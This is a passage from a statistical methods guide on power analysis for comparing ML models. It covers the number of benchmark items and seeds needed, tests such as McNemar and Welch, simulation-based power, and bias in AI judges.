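The assumption that σ² is zero has a much larger effect. It holds when the researcher uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct option as the score, instead of sampling an answer. She can do this for multiple-choice questions that the model answers immediately, but when the model reasons at length before answering, she has to work with sampled answers and their randomness.

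For right-or-wrong questions whose difficulty is spread evenly, σ² is 1/6 for each model. If the rest of Miller's example stays the same and each model answers each question once, the bracket grows from 1/9 to 1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 4/9, so the test needs four times as many questions, about 3,880.

More answers per question bring this number down, but never below 969. The table also covers another of Miller's examples, a benchmark with a fixed 198 questions and the same variances:

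| Answers per question (K) | Questions needed for a 3-point gap | Answers needed per model | Detectable gap with 198 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,876 | 3,876 | 13.3 points |
| 2 | 2,423 | 4,846 | 10.5 points |
| 4 | 1,696 | 6,784 | 8.8 points |
| 10 | 1,260 | 12,600 | 7.6 points |
| No limit | 969 | No limit | 6.6 points |

Miller gives 13.2 points for one answer and 7.5 for ten. The formula yields 13.27 and 7.57, so the published figures seem to be truncated rather than rounded.

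Ten answers to each of the 198 questions means 1,980 answers per model. If the researcher instead asked 1,980 different questions once each, she could detect a gap of 4.2 points rather than 7.6. Repeating questions is therefore the weaker choice when new ones are cheap, but it makes sense when they are expensive, for example because specialists have to write and check them. If a new question costs r times as much as one answer, and both models have the same σ², the cheapest design uses about √(r × σ²/ω²) answers per question. With the variances above, that is about 12 answers if a question costs as much as 100 answers, and one if a question costs no more than an answer.

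Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, to remove the randomness in its answers. Suppose a model's chance of being right on a set of true-or-false questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so its score on each question is fixed at 0 or 1. This removes the variance within questions but triples the variance between them, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single random answer per question (1/12 + 1/6), and the researcher can no longer reduce it by asking each question again. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score. If the chances of being right run evenly from one third to 1, the average is 67% at the normal setting and 75% at temperature zero.

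With sampled right-or-wrong answers, Miller's variances imply that the two models disagree on about 45% of the questions. Similar models disagree far less, and for two systems with a discordance rate of 3.6%, the McNemar formula gives 307 items for the same 3-point gap. Detecting a 3-point gap can therefore take anywhere from about 300 to nearly 4,000 items for plausible inputs, and a researcher cannot narrow that range without an estimate of how often the models disagree. The required number also depends on whether the questions are related, because several questions about one text carry less information than the formulas assume.

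### Cohen's h and separate samples

Sometimes pairing is impossible. Two chatbots may serve different users, or the only available results may come from different random subsets of a benchmark. The researcher then compares two independent proportions, and a common effect size for this is Cohen's h:

h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The variance of a right-or-wrong score depends on the accuracy. It is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%, so a gap of 5 points is easier to detect near the ends of the scale. The arcsine transformation makes the variance about 1/n whatever the accuracy, so the required number of items per group is 2C/h², the same form as for Cohen's d.

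The *pwr vignette*, a guide to an R package for power calculations, compares two gaps of 5 points. Distinguishing 55% from 50% (h = 0.100) requires 1,565 people per group, while distinguishing 10% from 5% (h = 0.192) requires 424. For accuracies of 81% and 79%, h is 0.050 and the result is again about 6,280 items per model. Cohen used the same labels for h as for d, calling 0.2 a small effect, so the h for this 2-point gap is a quarter of what he called small.

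Cohen's h is unsuitable when both models are tested on the same items, because it depends only on the two accuracies and not on how often the models disagree. For accuracies of 81% and 79%, h is 0.050 whether the discordance rate d is 5% or 30%, but the paired design needs about 970 items in the first case and 5,880 in the second. For McNemar's test, the free calculator G\*Power instead uses the discordance rate and the ratio of the two kinds of discordant items, which its 2017 manual calls the odds ratio. In the worked example these are 0.10 and 6/4 = 1.5. For a gap of δ, the ratio is (d + δ)/(d − δ). The manual reverses the terms of the denominator, which makes the ratio negative.

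A researcher who has only an unpaired calculator can multiply its per-group result by 1 − ρ. In the example, 6,276 × 0.311 gives 1,952, close to the direct result of 1,955.

Kotawala warns that this shortcut gives only half the required number with G\*Power and with R's pwr package. He reports that for accuracies of 65% and 60% both return 736 items per group, which is C/h² rather than 2C/h². The documentation contradicts this. The pwr reference manual, *Basic Functions for Power Analysis* (Champely, 2020), defines n as the number of observations per sample. In the vignette, the two-sample function returns 392.4 per group for h = 0.2, which is 2C/h²; C/h² would give 196. For G\*Power, UCLA's *two independent proportions power analysis* compares 30% with 15% and gets 121 people per group, where C/h² would give about 60. The example uses version 3.0.10 and Kotawala names version 3.1, but a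 change of that size between releases is implausible.

The most likely explanation is a mix-up of two functions. C/h² is the correct sample size for comparing one sample with a fixed value, such as a coin's share of heads with 50%, and pwr has a separate function for that test. For Kotawala's example, the correct two-sample figure is 1,471 per group. With his correlation of 0.30, the shortcut then gives 1,030 items, compared with 1,028 from the paired formula. His warning therefore applies to anyone who starts from the one-sample figure, not to users of the two-sample functions.

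Kotawala also describes Miller's formula as unpaired, but the formula has a covariance term, and Miller states that it is for a paired analysis. The saving by a factor of 2.15 is still valid as a comparison of a paired with an unpaired design, but it is not an improvement on Miller's method.

### A published detectable gap

Benchmark developers have begun to state the smallest gap their tests can detect. *PolyRoute* (Khan and K S, 2026) tests whether a model can send 322 customer support messages in 12 languages to the billing department, the technical department or neither. Khan and K S give the detectable gap as 3.42 × √(d/n). The constant is larger than 2.80 because they use α = 0.01 instead of 0.05, with the usual 80% power.

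The five best fine-tuned systems score between 93.8% and 96.6% and disagree with each other on 3.6% of the messages on average. The formula gives a detectable gap of 3.6 points, or 3.0 points at α = 0.05, and both are larger than the 2.8 points between the best and worst of the five. Khan and K S treat three of these systems, which differ only in how much training data they received in the test languages, as one cluster. They ask anyone who claims a gain of a few points to repeat the training with several seeds and check the gap by resampling the test items.

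The situation is even less favourable than the figure suggests, because an accuracy gap can never exceed the share of items on which two models disagree. With a discordance rate of 3.6%, a gap of 3.6 points would mean that all of the roughly 12 disputed messages favoured the same system. The benchmark's table of detectable gaps includes an impossible entry of 11.6 points for a single language with 26 messages and 3% discordance. The formula relies on a normal approximation that fails when disagreements are few. The table's general conclusion, that 26 messages are too few to compare systems reliably, still holds. Even at a discordance rate of 25%, the formula gives a detectable gap of 34 points, and the developers don't rank systems by language.

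The developers would need about 4,200 messages, 13 times as many as they have, to detect a 1-point gap between systems this similar at the benchmark's own α. Part of the disagreement between systems also comes from the random seed rather than the training recipe. When Khan and K S trained the best recipe with three different seeds, any two of the resulting models gave different answers on 2.7% of the messages.

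## How many training runs are needed to compare two training methods?

Comparing two training methods takes several runs of each, because each trained model is only one observation. The clinical trial formula N = 2Cσ²/δ² still gives a rough value for N, the number of runs per method, where σ is now the standard deviation of the final score across runs. But N is often below ten, and with so few runs the formula's normal approximation overstates the strength of the evidence.

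### Welch's t-test for two sets of runs

Researchers have to estimate σ from the same runs. Five runs give a crude estimate, and if it is too low, an ordinary gap between the methods looks large. The t-test accounts for this by using the t-distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the gap must exceed 2.31 standard errors with five runs per method and 2.78 with three, compared with 1.96 under the normal distribution.

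The ordinary t-test also assumes that both methods vary equally from run to run, which two algorithms rarely do. Welch's version, published in 1947, drops this assumption. With average scores x̄₁ and x̄₂, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and N runs per method:

t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂)/√((s₁² + s₂²)/N)

The researcher compares t with a t-distribution whose shape depends on the degrees of freedom, ν:

ν = (N − 1)(s₁² + s₂²)²/(s₁⁴ + s₂⁴)

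If both methods vary equally, ν is 2(N − 1). If one method accounts for nearly all the variation, ν falls towards N − 1 and the threshold rises.

### A worked example from reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the same algorithm can do well with one random seed and badly with another. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) works through a power analysis for this setting, comparing two versions of the DDPG algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. One version explores by adding noise to the robot's actions, and the other by adding noise to the network's parameters.

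A pilot study with five seeds per version gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The difference is 1,382 and its standard error is √((1,341² + 990²)/5) = 745, so t = 1.85 with 7.4 degrees of freedom. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two versions were equally good, is about 0.1, which is not significant.

They then calculated how likely the test was to miss a true difference of 1,382. The probability was 51% with five seeds and 19% with ten, just under the usual limit of 20%, so they ran ten seeds per version. The averages were now 3,690 and 5,323, and the difference was significant.

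The figures of 51% and 19% come from a one-sided threshold, which tests for an advantage in only one direction. With the two-sided test used elsewhere in the example, the same calculation gives about 68% and 31%, and 80% power requires 13 seeds per version instead of ten. The normal formula, C(s₁² + s₂²)/δ², gives 12, one fewer than the calculation with the t-distribution. All these numbers depend on uncertain standard deviations, estimated from only five runs.

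### False alarms with few runs

Colas and colleagues also compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm with the same code. The learning curves looked clearly different on a plot, Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and a bootstrap test also found a significant difference.

One false alarm is little evidence that a test is faulty, since a test at the 5% level produces one in every twenty comparisons of identical methods on average. One study measured the false alarm rate by repeatedly drawing two random groups of N runs from 42 runs of the same algorithm and counting how often each test declared a difference. With five runs per group, the bootstrap declared one about 10% of the time and Welch's test somewhat more than 5%.

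The bootstrap test repeatedly redraws each set of runs with replacement, calculates the difference between their averages each time, and checks whether the middle 95% of these differences excludes zero. With five runs, the redrawn averages vary only about √(4/5) times as much as they should, and the test doesn't account for σ being poorly estimated. For normally distributed scores, the two faults together would give a false alarm rate of about 12%.

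*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats the measured rates as a warning from one study, not as a general argument for one test over another. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) supports the warning about the bootstrap with wider simulations. It compares six tests on normal scores, skewed scores and scores with two peaks, which occur when some runs learn the task and others fail. It advises against the bootstrap below 50 runs per method and against permutation tests, which shuffle the method labels, below ten. Welch's test was among the most reliable, but its false positive rate reached about 10% when only one method's scores were skewed. The paper suggests α = 0.01 in doubtful cases, which raises the planning constant from 7.85 to 11.68 and so requires about 50% more runs.

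The same simulations give the power of Welch's test for normally distributed scores with equal standard deviations:

| Runs per method (N) | Cohen's d = 0.5 | d = 1 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | – |
| 50 | 69% | – | – |
| 100 | 94% | – | – |

The t-test needs 64, 17 and 6 runs per method for 80% power at these three effect sizes, while the normal approximation gives 63, 16 and 4.

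Colas and colleagues ran the algorithms SAC and TD3 on Half-Cheetah 192 times each and found an effect size of d = 0.93 in favour of SAC. The t-test formula gives about 20 runs per algorithm to detect a difference of this size. Colas and colleagues estimate 10 to 15, which seems inconsistent with the 55% power in their own table for ten runs at d = 1.

### The probability that one method beats another

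Welch's test checks whether the average scores differ. Bouthillier and colleagues instead propose P(A > B), the probability that a single run of method A scores higher than a single run of method B. This probability is 0.5 if the methods are equally good. Researchers can estimate it by pairing runs of A and B, ideally with the same data split and seeds within each pair, and calculating the share of pairs in which A scores higher.

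"Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks" calls method A better than method B only if the result is both significant and meaningful. It is significant if the 95% confidence interval for P(A > B), the probability that a run of A outscores a run of B, lies entirely above 0.5. It is meaningful if the interval's upper end exceeds a threshold γ, for which the paper recommends 0.75. For normally distributed scores with equal spread, P(A > B) = 0.75 corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.95, close to the gap between the reinforcement learning algorithms SAC and TD3.

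The number of runs comes from a formula that Noether published in 1987 for the Mann–Whitney test, a test based on ranks. That test compares every run of A with every run of B and calculates the share of these N² comparisons that A wins. If the methods are equally good, this share scatters around 0.5 with a variance of about 1/(6N). Its standard error is therefore 1/√(6N), and the distance from 0.5 to γ must cover the usual two z values:

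γ − 0.5 = (z for 1 − α plus z for 1 − β)/√(6N)

N = (z for 1 − α plus z for 1 − β)²/(6(γ − 0.5)²)

For a one-sided test with α and β both 0.05, each z is 1.645 and N = 3.29²/(6 × 0.0625) = 28.9, or 29 runs per method. Lowering the power from 95% to 80% reduces this to 17. At 95% power, 181 runs per method are needed if γ = 0.6, and 722 if γ = 0.55.

The 29 runs are too few for the decision rule. Noether's formula assumes all 841 comparisons between 29 runs of A and 29 of B, but the proposed estimate uses only the 29 matched pairs. To pass the rule, A must win at least 20 of them. If its true chance of winning is 0.75, this happens about 83% of the time, not 95%. Reaching 95% takes about 46 pairs. Pairing can still help when a data split affects both methods similarly, because A then wins a larger share of the pairs than it would against unmatched runs of B.

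Bouthillier and colleagues compared the rule with two common ways of picking a winner, in a simulation based on the variances they had measured:

| Decision rule | False positives | Real improvements missed |
|---|---|---|
| One run per method, gap above a fixed threshold | about 10% | about 75% |
| Average of 50 runs, gap above the same threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| P(A > B) with 50 runs | about 5% | about 30% |

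The fixed threshold was two standard deviations of a single run, chosen to match the average improvement in published results. Averaging 50 runs did worse than expected because it makes the measured gap more precise, so a method that is truly one standard deviation better will almost never exceed that threshold. A t-test avoids this problem because its threshold shrinks as N grows. The simulation is therefore good evidence against fixed thresholds, but it does not show that P(A > B) works better than Welch's test. The 30% rate of missed improvements also comes from the lower-compute design, which uses a single hyperparameter search, so its 50 runs share an error.

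### Ranks or averages

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) recommends rank tests as the default for computer science data, while Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's test. In Colas and colleagues' 2019 simulations, the Mann–Whitney test, a rank test, gave false positives more than 10% of the time when two-peaked scores had unequal spread. When one method had skewed scores and the other did not, the false positive rate rose further as they added runs.

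Much of the disagreement comes from the tests measuring different things. The simulations gave both methods the same median and counted any significant result as a false positive. But the Mann–Whitney test is sensitive to P(A > B), the probability that a run of method A outscores a run of method B, which can differ from 0.5 even when the medians are equal, as Krishnamachari notes in his caveats. The Mann–Whitney test is therefore suitable for a claim that one method usually wins, and Welch's test for a claim about average scores.

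Rank tests also have an advantage when the two methods' results have distributions with the same skewed shape. With 20 runs per method and d = 0.5, the Mann–Whitney test had 63% power on such data, against 40% for Welch's t-test. With only three runs per method, however, the Mann–Whitney test can't reach p < 0.05. The two methods' results can be interleaved in only 20 ways, so the two-sided p is 0.1 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

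The interquartile mean also limits the influence of unusual runs, by dropping the top and bottom quarter of the scores and averaging the rest. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues proposed it in 2021 for comparing reinforcement learning algorithms, together with bootstrap confidence intervals. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies it to nine seeds per method, discarding the two best and two worst and averaging the middle five. On normally distributed scores, the interquartile mean needs about 20% more runs than the ordinary mean for the same precision. It also describes only the typical run, so if a method fails completely in two runs out of nine, the average leaves those failures out. Researchers who care about reliability should report them separately.

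### Why cross-validation folds are not independent runs

Cross-validation seems to provide repeated runs from a single dataset. In the ten-fold version, the researcher divides the data into ten parts, trains on nine and tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. This gives ten scores per method and ten paired differences between the methods.

The ten differences are not independent, because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. If one method happens to suit this dataset, it will do well in most folds. Bouthillier and colleagues warn that cross-validation underestimates the variance for this reason.

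Nadeau and Bengio (2000), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, proposed a correction. It starts from the formula for correlated averages, which gives the average of k differences a variance of σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. But the spread among the folds, s², underestimates σ², because a shift that all the folds share does not show up in it. On average, s² equals σ²(1 − ρ). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the factor that should multiply s²:

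variance of the average = s² × (1/k + ρ/(1 − ρ))

The correlation between folds can't be estimated from the fold results, so Nadeau and Bengio set it to the share of the data in each test set. With ten folds, ρ = 0.1 and the factor multiplying the sample variance is 1/10 + 1/9 = 0.211. An ordinary t-test uses 1/10, so its standard error is too small by a factor of 1.45.

Suppose method A leads by an average of 1.0 point over ten folds, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The ordinary test gives t = 1.0/(1.2 × √0.1) = 2.64, above the threshold of 2.26 for ten differences. The corrected test gives t = 1.0/(1.2 × √0.211) = 1.81, which is not significant.

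Repeating the cross-validation with new random divisions helps only a little. Ten repetitions give 100 differences, but the factor is 1/100 + 1/9 = 0.121, and more repetitions cannot bring it below 0.111. The correction is approximate here because it assumes a value for ρ and was designed for random splits, not folds. It is still much more accurate than treating the folds as independent.

### Dietterich's comparison of five tests

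Thomas Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, measured how often five tests report a difference between algorithms that perform equally well:

| Test | False alarms |
|---|---|
| Difference of two proportions, on one test set | High in some situations |
| Paired t-test over many random train–test splits | High in some situations |
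| Paired t-test over ten folds | Somewhat elevated |
| McNemar's test on one test set | Low |
| 5×2 cross-validation test | Acceptable |

He advised never using the first two. With 30 random splits that each hold out a third of the data, an ordinary t-test multiplies s² by 1/30, or 0.033, while the corrected test multiplies it by 1/30 + 1/2 = 0.533. The ordinary standard error is therefore too small by a factor of four, and adding splits increases that factor.

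Dietterich proposed the 5×2 test, in which the researcher divides the data in half, trains on one half and tests on the other, swaps them, and repeats the whole procedure five times. The two training sets in each round share no examples, but training sets from different rounds overlap. The ten-fold test had the most power but also gave extra false alarms, and the 5×2 test had slightly more power than McNemar's. Dietterich recommended McNemar's test for algorithms that a researcher can run only once, and the 5×2 test when ten runs are feasible.

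His advice predates deep learning. Bouthillier and colleagues note that he focused on variance from data sampling, and later work added other sources, such as initialisation and hyperparameter search.

### How many seeds researchers use now

Rules that fix the number of runs are common. Krishnamachari suggests at least ten seeds and calls 30 comfortable. For paired runs he gives the formula N ≈ 8/(Δ/s)², where Δ is the smallest improvement worth detecting and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Ten pairs give 80% power only for gaps at least as large as s, and 30 pairs for gaps of at least about half of s. *Experimental Standards for Deep Learning in Natural Language Processing Research* (Ulmer, Bassignana and colleagues, 2022) advises setting the number from the observed variance instead, which makes more sense because variance differs so much between experiments.

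Two recent measurements on language models show how much the required number of runs can vary. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) reports standard deviations below 0.5 points across five training runs on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With that little variation, three runs per method can detect a 2-point gap. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead, the formula would give 16 runs per method for a 5-point gain, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. For the Greek reasoning models, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate 11 seeds per method to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. These figures match the formula at 90% power, and at 80% it gives about 8 and 30.

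Where a run takes minutes, researchers can afford such numbers. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses 50 seeds per variant, enough for its bootstrap intervals to be reasonably safe. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained two small agents with 30 seeds each on a grid-world task, at about five minutes per run on a laptop. He then tested every trained agent three more times, to separate differences between seeds from the randomness of the test itself. His formula for the number of paired seeds is:

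N = CV/δ², with V = σ²(seed) + σ²(seed × map)/n + σ²(test noise)/(n × r)

Here n is the number of test maps and r is the number of times each agent plays each map. Increasing n and r shrinks the last two terms, but only more training runs reduce the effect of the first.

About ten paired seeds were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. But many papers report only whether an agent "acquired" the task, meaning its score passed a set level. For this yes-or-no result, 76% of the variation between runs was test noise, and detecting the same gap would have taken about 100 seeds. Comparing the underlying scores instead may therefore save more computing than any choice of statistical test.

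Reinforcement learning on large language models takes far more compute per run, and three seeds are common. *Budget Internalization* (2026) repeats six training conditions with three seeds each, and all 18 runs show the same pattern of gains and losses against the original model. This consistency supports the direction of the effect, but three seeds give little information about its size. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses up to 32 seeds for some comparisons. It treats the seed as the unit of replication, noting that 200 test questions are not equivalent to 200 independent seeds.

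That study uses a permutation test for paired runs, which compares the observed result with the results from every possible combination of sign flips on the paired differences. With N pairs, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^N, which is 0.25 for three seeds, 0.0625 for five and 0.031 for six, so five seeds can never give a significant result at the 5% level. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, trains with five seeds per task but applies the test to pairs matched by both seed and test episode. This gives many more pairs, but episodes played by the same trained agent are not independent, so a small p-value is evidence about those five agents and not about the training method.

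### When a run costs too much to repeat

A team that can train only one model per method can still use McNemar's test, with enough test items, to check whether one finished model beats the other. But it can't attribute a gain to the method without some idea of how much results vary between runs. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) describes an early experiment with a single seed that suggested storing a model's weights in a compact 4-bit format did not reduce its quality. He retracted the claim after it failed a check against the measured variation between seeds.

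If similar experiments provide an estimate of σ, the formula gives the detectable gap for one run per method:

minimum detectable effect = σ × √(2C) = 3.96σ

With one run of each method, the smallest detectable gap is about 2 points if the standard deviation σ is 0.5 points, and about 17 points for the Greek models, where σ is 4.4 points. If the team already has many runs of the baseline, only the new method's single run adds much noise, and the detectable gap falls to 2.80σ. Both calculations assume that the new method's results vary as much as those of the runs used to estimate σ.

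A team can also repeat only part of its experiment. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) compares many ways of dividing a training budget and shows the variation across three seeds for some of the results. Running every division with three seeds would have tripled the computing required. Repeating only some runs is a reasonable use of limited computing if they include the comparison that the main claim depends on.

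Measuring each run more precisely also helps. In the study with 50 seeds, one type of agent fluctuated strongly between checkpoints late in training, so each seed's final score is the average of its scores at the last checkpoints. This takes little extra computing and lowers σ whenever part of the variation between runs comes from when training happened to stop.

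## What can be done when a metric or design has no power formula?

The calculations so far all start from a formula for the variance of an average. Some metrics are not averages over test items, and some designs mix several sources of noise. In these cases a researcher can estimate power by generating many simulated datasets and counting how often the planned test detects the effect.

### Power by simulation

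Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, set out a general procedure for experiments in language processing:

1. Choose the statistical test, the significance level and the sample size.
2. Write down a random process that would produce the data if the assumed effect were real.
3. Use this process to create an artificial dataset of the chosen size, and run the test on it.
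4. Repeat this many times, preferably thousands.
5. Take as the power the share of datasets with a significant result in the right direction.

The choice of test comes first because it determines how detailed the artificial data must be. McNemar's test, for example, needs only the accuracy gap and the discordance rate.

In the paper's opening example, 65% of a population prefers dialogue system B to system A. Each simulated study represents a person's preference with a coin flip that lands on B 65% of the time, then tests whether the share preferring B differs from 50%. More than 80% of simulated studies with 100 people find a significant preference for B, compared with only about 30% of those with 25 people.

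This case is simple enough to check exactly. With 100 people, at least 61 must choose B for a significant result, which happens about 83% of the time. With 25 people, at least 18 must, which happens about 31% of the time. The formula for comparing one share with a fixed value, C/h², gives a sample size of 85 for 80% power.

In the small study, a result for B is significant only if it reaches at least 18 out of 25, or 72%, so every significant result for B overstates the true 65%. Simulation can measure this exaggeration too. For a 500-item test with a true gap of 2 points and a discordance rate of 10%, Card and colleagues estimate that power is about 25% and that significant gaps average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 items, power is nearly 80% and the factor is 1.1. The formula for paired items gives a power of 29% for the 500-item test. A stricter version of McNemar's test would cause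 about this much difference, and simulation reflects it because it runs the actual test.

Power estimated by simulation has a standard error of √(power × (1 − power)/repetitions). At a true power of 80%, the standard error is 2.8 percentage points with 200 repetitions and 0.4 with 10,000. Running the same simulation with an effect of zero estimates the false positive rate, which is worth checking whenever the test relies on an approximation.

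### Translations scored with BLEU

BLEU scores a machine translation system by counting the word sequences that its output shares with human translations. It pools these counts over the whole test set before calculating the score, so a system's BLEU is not an average of sentence scores, and the usual variance formula does not apply.

Researchers can still test a difference in BLEU between two systems with a randomisation test. They swap the systems' translations for a random subset of sentences, recalculate the difference, and repeat this thousands of times. If the systems were equally good, the system labels would be arbitrary, so the observed difference should look like the differences after swapping. The observed difference is significant if it falls far out in the tails of the distribution of those differences.

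Translated text is scarce and most of it goes into training, so Card and colleagues could not easily estimate power by scoring the systems on many fresh sets of sentences. They instead modelled the quantities the test uses. Let eᵢ be the change in the BLEU difference when the two systems' translations of sentence i alone are swapped. They found that the sum of these changes over a subset of sentences closely approximates the effect of swapping the whole subset at once. A simulated dataset can therefore be a list of eᵢ values, with no text.

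For some sentences the swap changes nothing. For the others, the changes roughly follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal curve. With a true gap of δ and n sentences, the process is:

- with probability P₀, eᵢ = 0
- otherwise, eᵢ comes from a Laplace distribution with centre −2δ/(n(1 − P₀)) and scale b₀/n

Swapping every sentence turns a gap of δ into −δ, a total change of −2δ, and this determines the centre. The parameter b₀ controls how much the changes vary. Card and colleagues estimated both P₀ and b₀ from four pairs of English–German systems, and found values of 0.09 to 0.19 for P₀ and 22.5 to 29.4 for b₀. With the average values, a test set of 2,000 sentences has about 75% power to detect a gap of 1 BLEU point.

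Once the process is this simple, a formula can check the result. A Laplace distribution with scale b has variance 2b², and the measured gap is minus half the sum of the eᵢ. Ignoring a tiny term from the centre, its standard error is:

SE = b₀ × √((1 − P₀)/(2n))

With the average values and n = 2,000, the standard error is 0.38 points. A 1-point gap is then 2.62 standard errors, which gives a power of about 75%, the same as in the simulation. Reaching 80% power would take about 2,300 test sentences for a 1-point gap and about 9,100 for a half-point gap. Using the values from each of the four fitted pairs separately, instead of their average, gives a power between 62% and 85% for the 1-point gap at n = 2,000. All four pairs come from one language pair.

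### Ratings by people

When people grade a model's output on a scale, such as 1 to 5, the ratings vary for several reasons. Some raters are harsher than others, and some texts are better than others. Raters also differ in how much they like the new model's style, and the new model does better on some items than on others. A simulation that treats all raters as identical will overestimate power.

Card and colleagues therefore describe each rating, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with a mixed-effects model, a regression that includes random differences between raters and between items. It needs seven parameters. They took two sets of values for the five sources of variation from large published datasets in which many people had rated the same texts:

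| Parameter | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the baseline | chosen | chosen |
| True gap between the models | chosen | chosen |
| Differences in raters' overall severity (SD) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Differences between raters in the gap they see (SD) | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Differences in items' overall quality (SD) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Differences between items in the gap (SD) | 0.13 | 0.14 |
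| Remaining noise (SD) | 0.16 | 0.26 |

They simulated 200 experiments for each design. The most common design in the papers they surveyed had three raters and 100 items. In the high-variance setting, which most of their datasets resembled, this design fell short of 80% power unless the gap was about 0.2 or more, a fifth of the whole scale. Even with low variance, detecting a gap of 0.05 on 100 items took ten or more ratings per item.

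An approximate formula shows why. If R raters each score all n items for both models, severity and overall quality cancel out of the comparison, and the variance of the measured gap is:

σ²(gap between raters)/R + σ²(gap between items)/n + 2σ²(noise)/(R × n)

More items shrink only the last two terms. In the high-variance setting with three raters and 100 items, the first term makes up 86% of the total. Multiplying the standard error by 2.80 gives the detectable gap:

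| Design | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 raters, 100 items | 0.083 | 0.19 |
| 3 raters, unlimited items | 0.065 | 0.18 |
| 10 raters, 100 items | 0.055 | 0.11 |
| 75 raters, 100 items, 4 items per rater | 0.053 | 0.08 |

The first and last designs both collect 300 ratings per model, but the last spreads them over 25 times as many people. *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) reports a similar simulation with 100 documents, three judgements per summary and 3 to 75 raters in total. Power dropped sharply when only a few raters took part.

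Three raters are probably even less adequate than these figures suggest. Card and colleagues counted a result as significant when its t-value exceeded 1.96, but that threshold is too low for three raters, as it is for three training runs. If differences between raters are the main source of noise, t can fall outside ±1.96 about 19% of the time when the models are equally good.

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) later found similar limits for summarization, using a large collection of human judgements of how much of a reference summary's content each system reproduced. For systems 1 to 2 points apart, 100 examples gave a power of only about 0.20, and 500 examples gave about 0.50.

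### F1, ranking metrics and real scores

The same procedure works for F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are truly positive) with recall (the share of positive items that the model flags). Like BLEU, F1 is not an average over items. Card and colleagues suggest drawing each item's true label, then both models' predictions from a table of four outcomes for that label, in which both models flag the item, neither does, only the first does, or only the second does. The randomisation test then compares the two F1 scores. With two labels, this requires the share of positive items and three free values from each table, seven numbers in all.

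The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a model scores a random positive item above a random negative one, so a simulation must generate scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. For each item, the researcher draws a pair of scores, one per model, from one distribution if the item is positive and another if it is negative. The two scores must be correlated, or the simulation will leave out the benefit of testing both models on the same items.

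A researcher who already has results can resample them instead of assuming a distribution. Ulmer and colleagues describe bootstrap power analysis for choosing the number of training runs. The researcher adds a constant to the existing scores, resamples the original and the shifted scores many times, and records the share of resamples in which a test finds the difference. If that share is low, the researcher needs more runs. This method keeps the shape of the observed scores, including outliers. But with only a handful of runs, the observed spread can be misleading, and five runs that happen to score close together will suggest too much power.

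### Scores from AI judges

Language models now grade many outputs that people used to rate. A power simulation for an experiment graded this way has to include the judge's systematic biases as well as random noise. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that turn recordings into sheet music. Listeners and AI judges heard the original recording and two computer performances of the transcriptions, and chose the performance closer to the original.

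The AI judge preferred whichever candidate came first about 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues had their main judge compare each pair in both orders to cancel this out. Other biases are harder to remove. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo tried nine common significance tests on simulated judge scores and found false positive rates far above 5% when researchers treated the scores as human ratings. In one setting the rate was about 37%, even though the judge's yes-or-no verdicts agreed with human ones at a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.81, which researchers usually call almost perfect.

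Adding more judged items makes this worse, because the test becomes surer of a difference that comes from the judge. Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses people's ratings of a random subset to estimate the judge's average error, subtracts it, and includes the uncertainty of that estimate in the test. In his simulations the corrected tests kept false positives close to 5%. For planning, he gives the number of human ratings that the combined design is worth:

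effective ratings = L/(1 − r²(1 − L/n))

Here L is the number of items that people rate, n is the number that the judge scores, and r is the correlation between the human ratings and the judge's scores. When r² is below 0.2, the judge adds almost nothing. In one of his examples, which used real essays on four topics with 30 human ratings per topic, r² was 0.42 and the design was equivalent to about 47 human ratings per topic. This lowers the detectable effect by about a fifth. The judge's uncorrected scores showed a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.0002), but trained raters' scores for all the essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

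Simulation can also help decide whether a judge may replace human annotators. *AltRA-Test* (2026) recommends at least 100 items for this decision, based on simulations and 20 datasets. Judges that passed the test with 300 items had usually passed with about 100.

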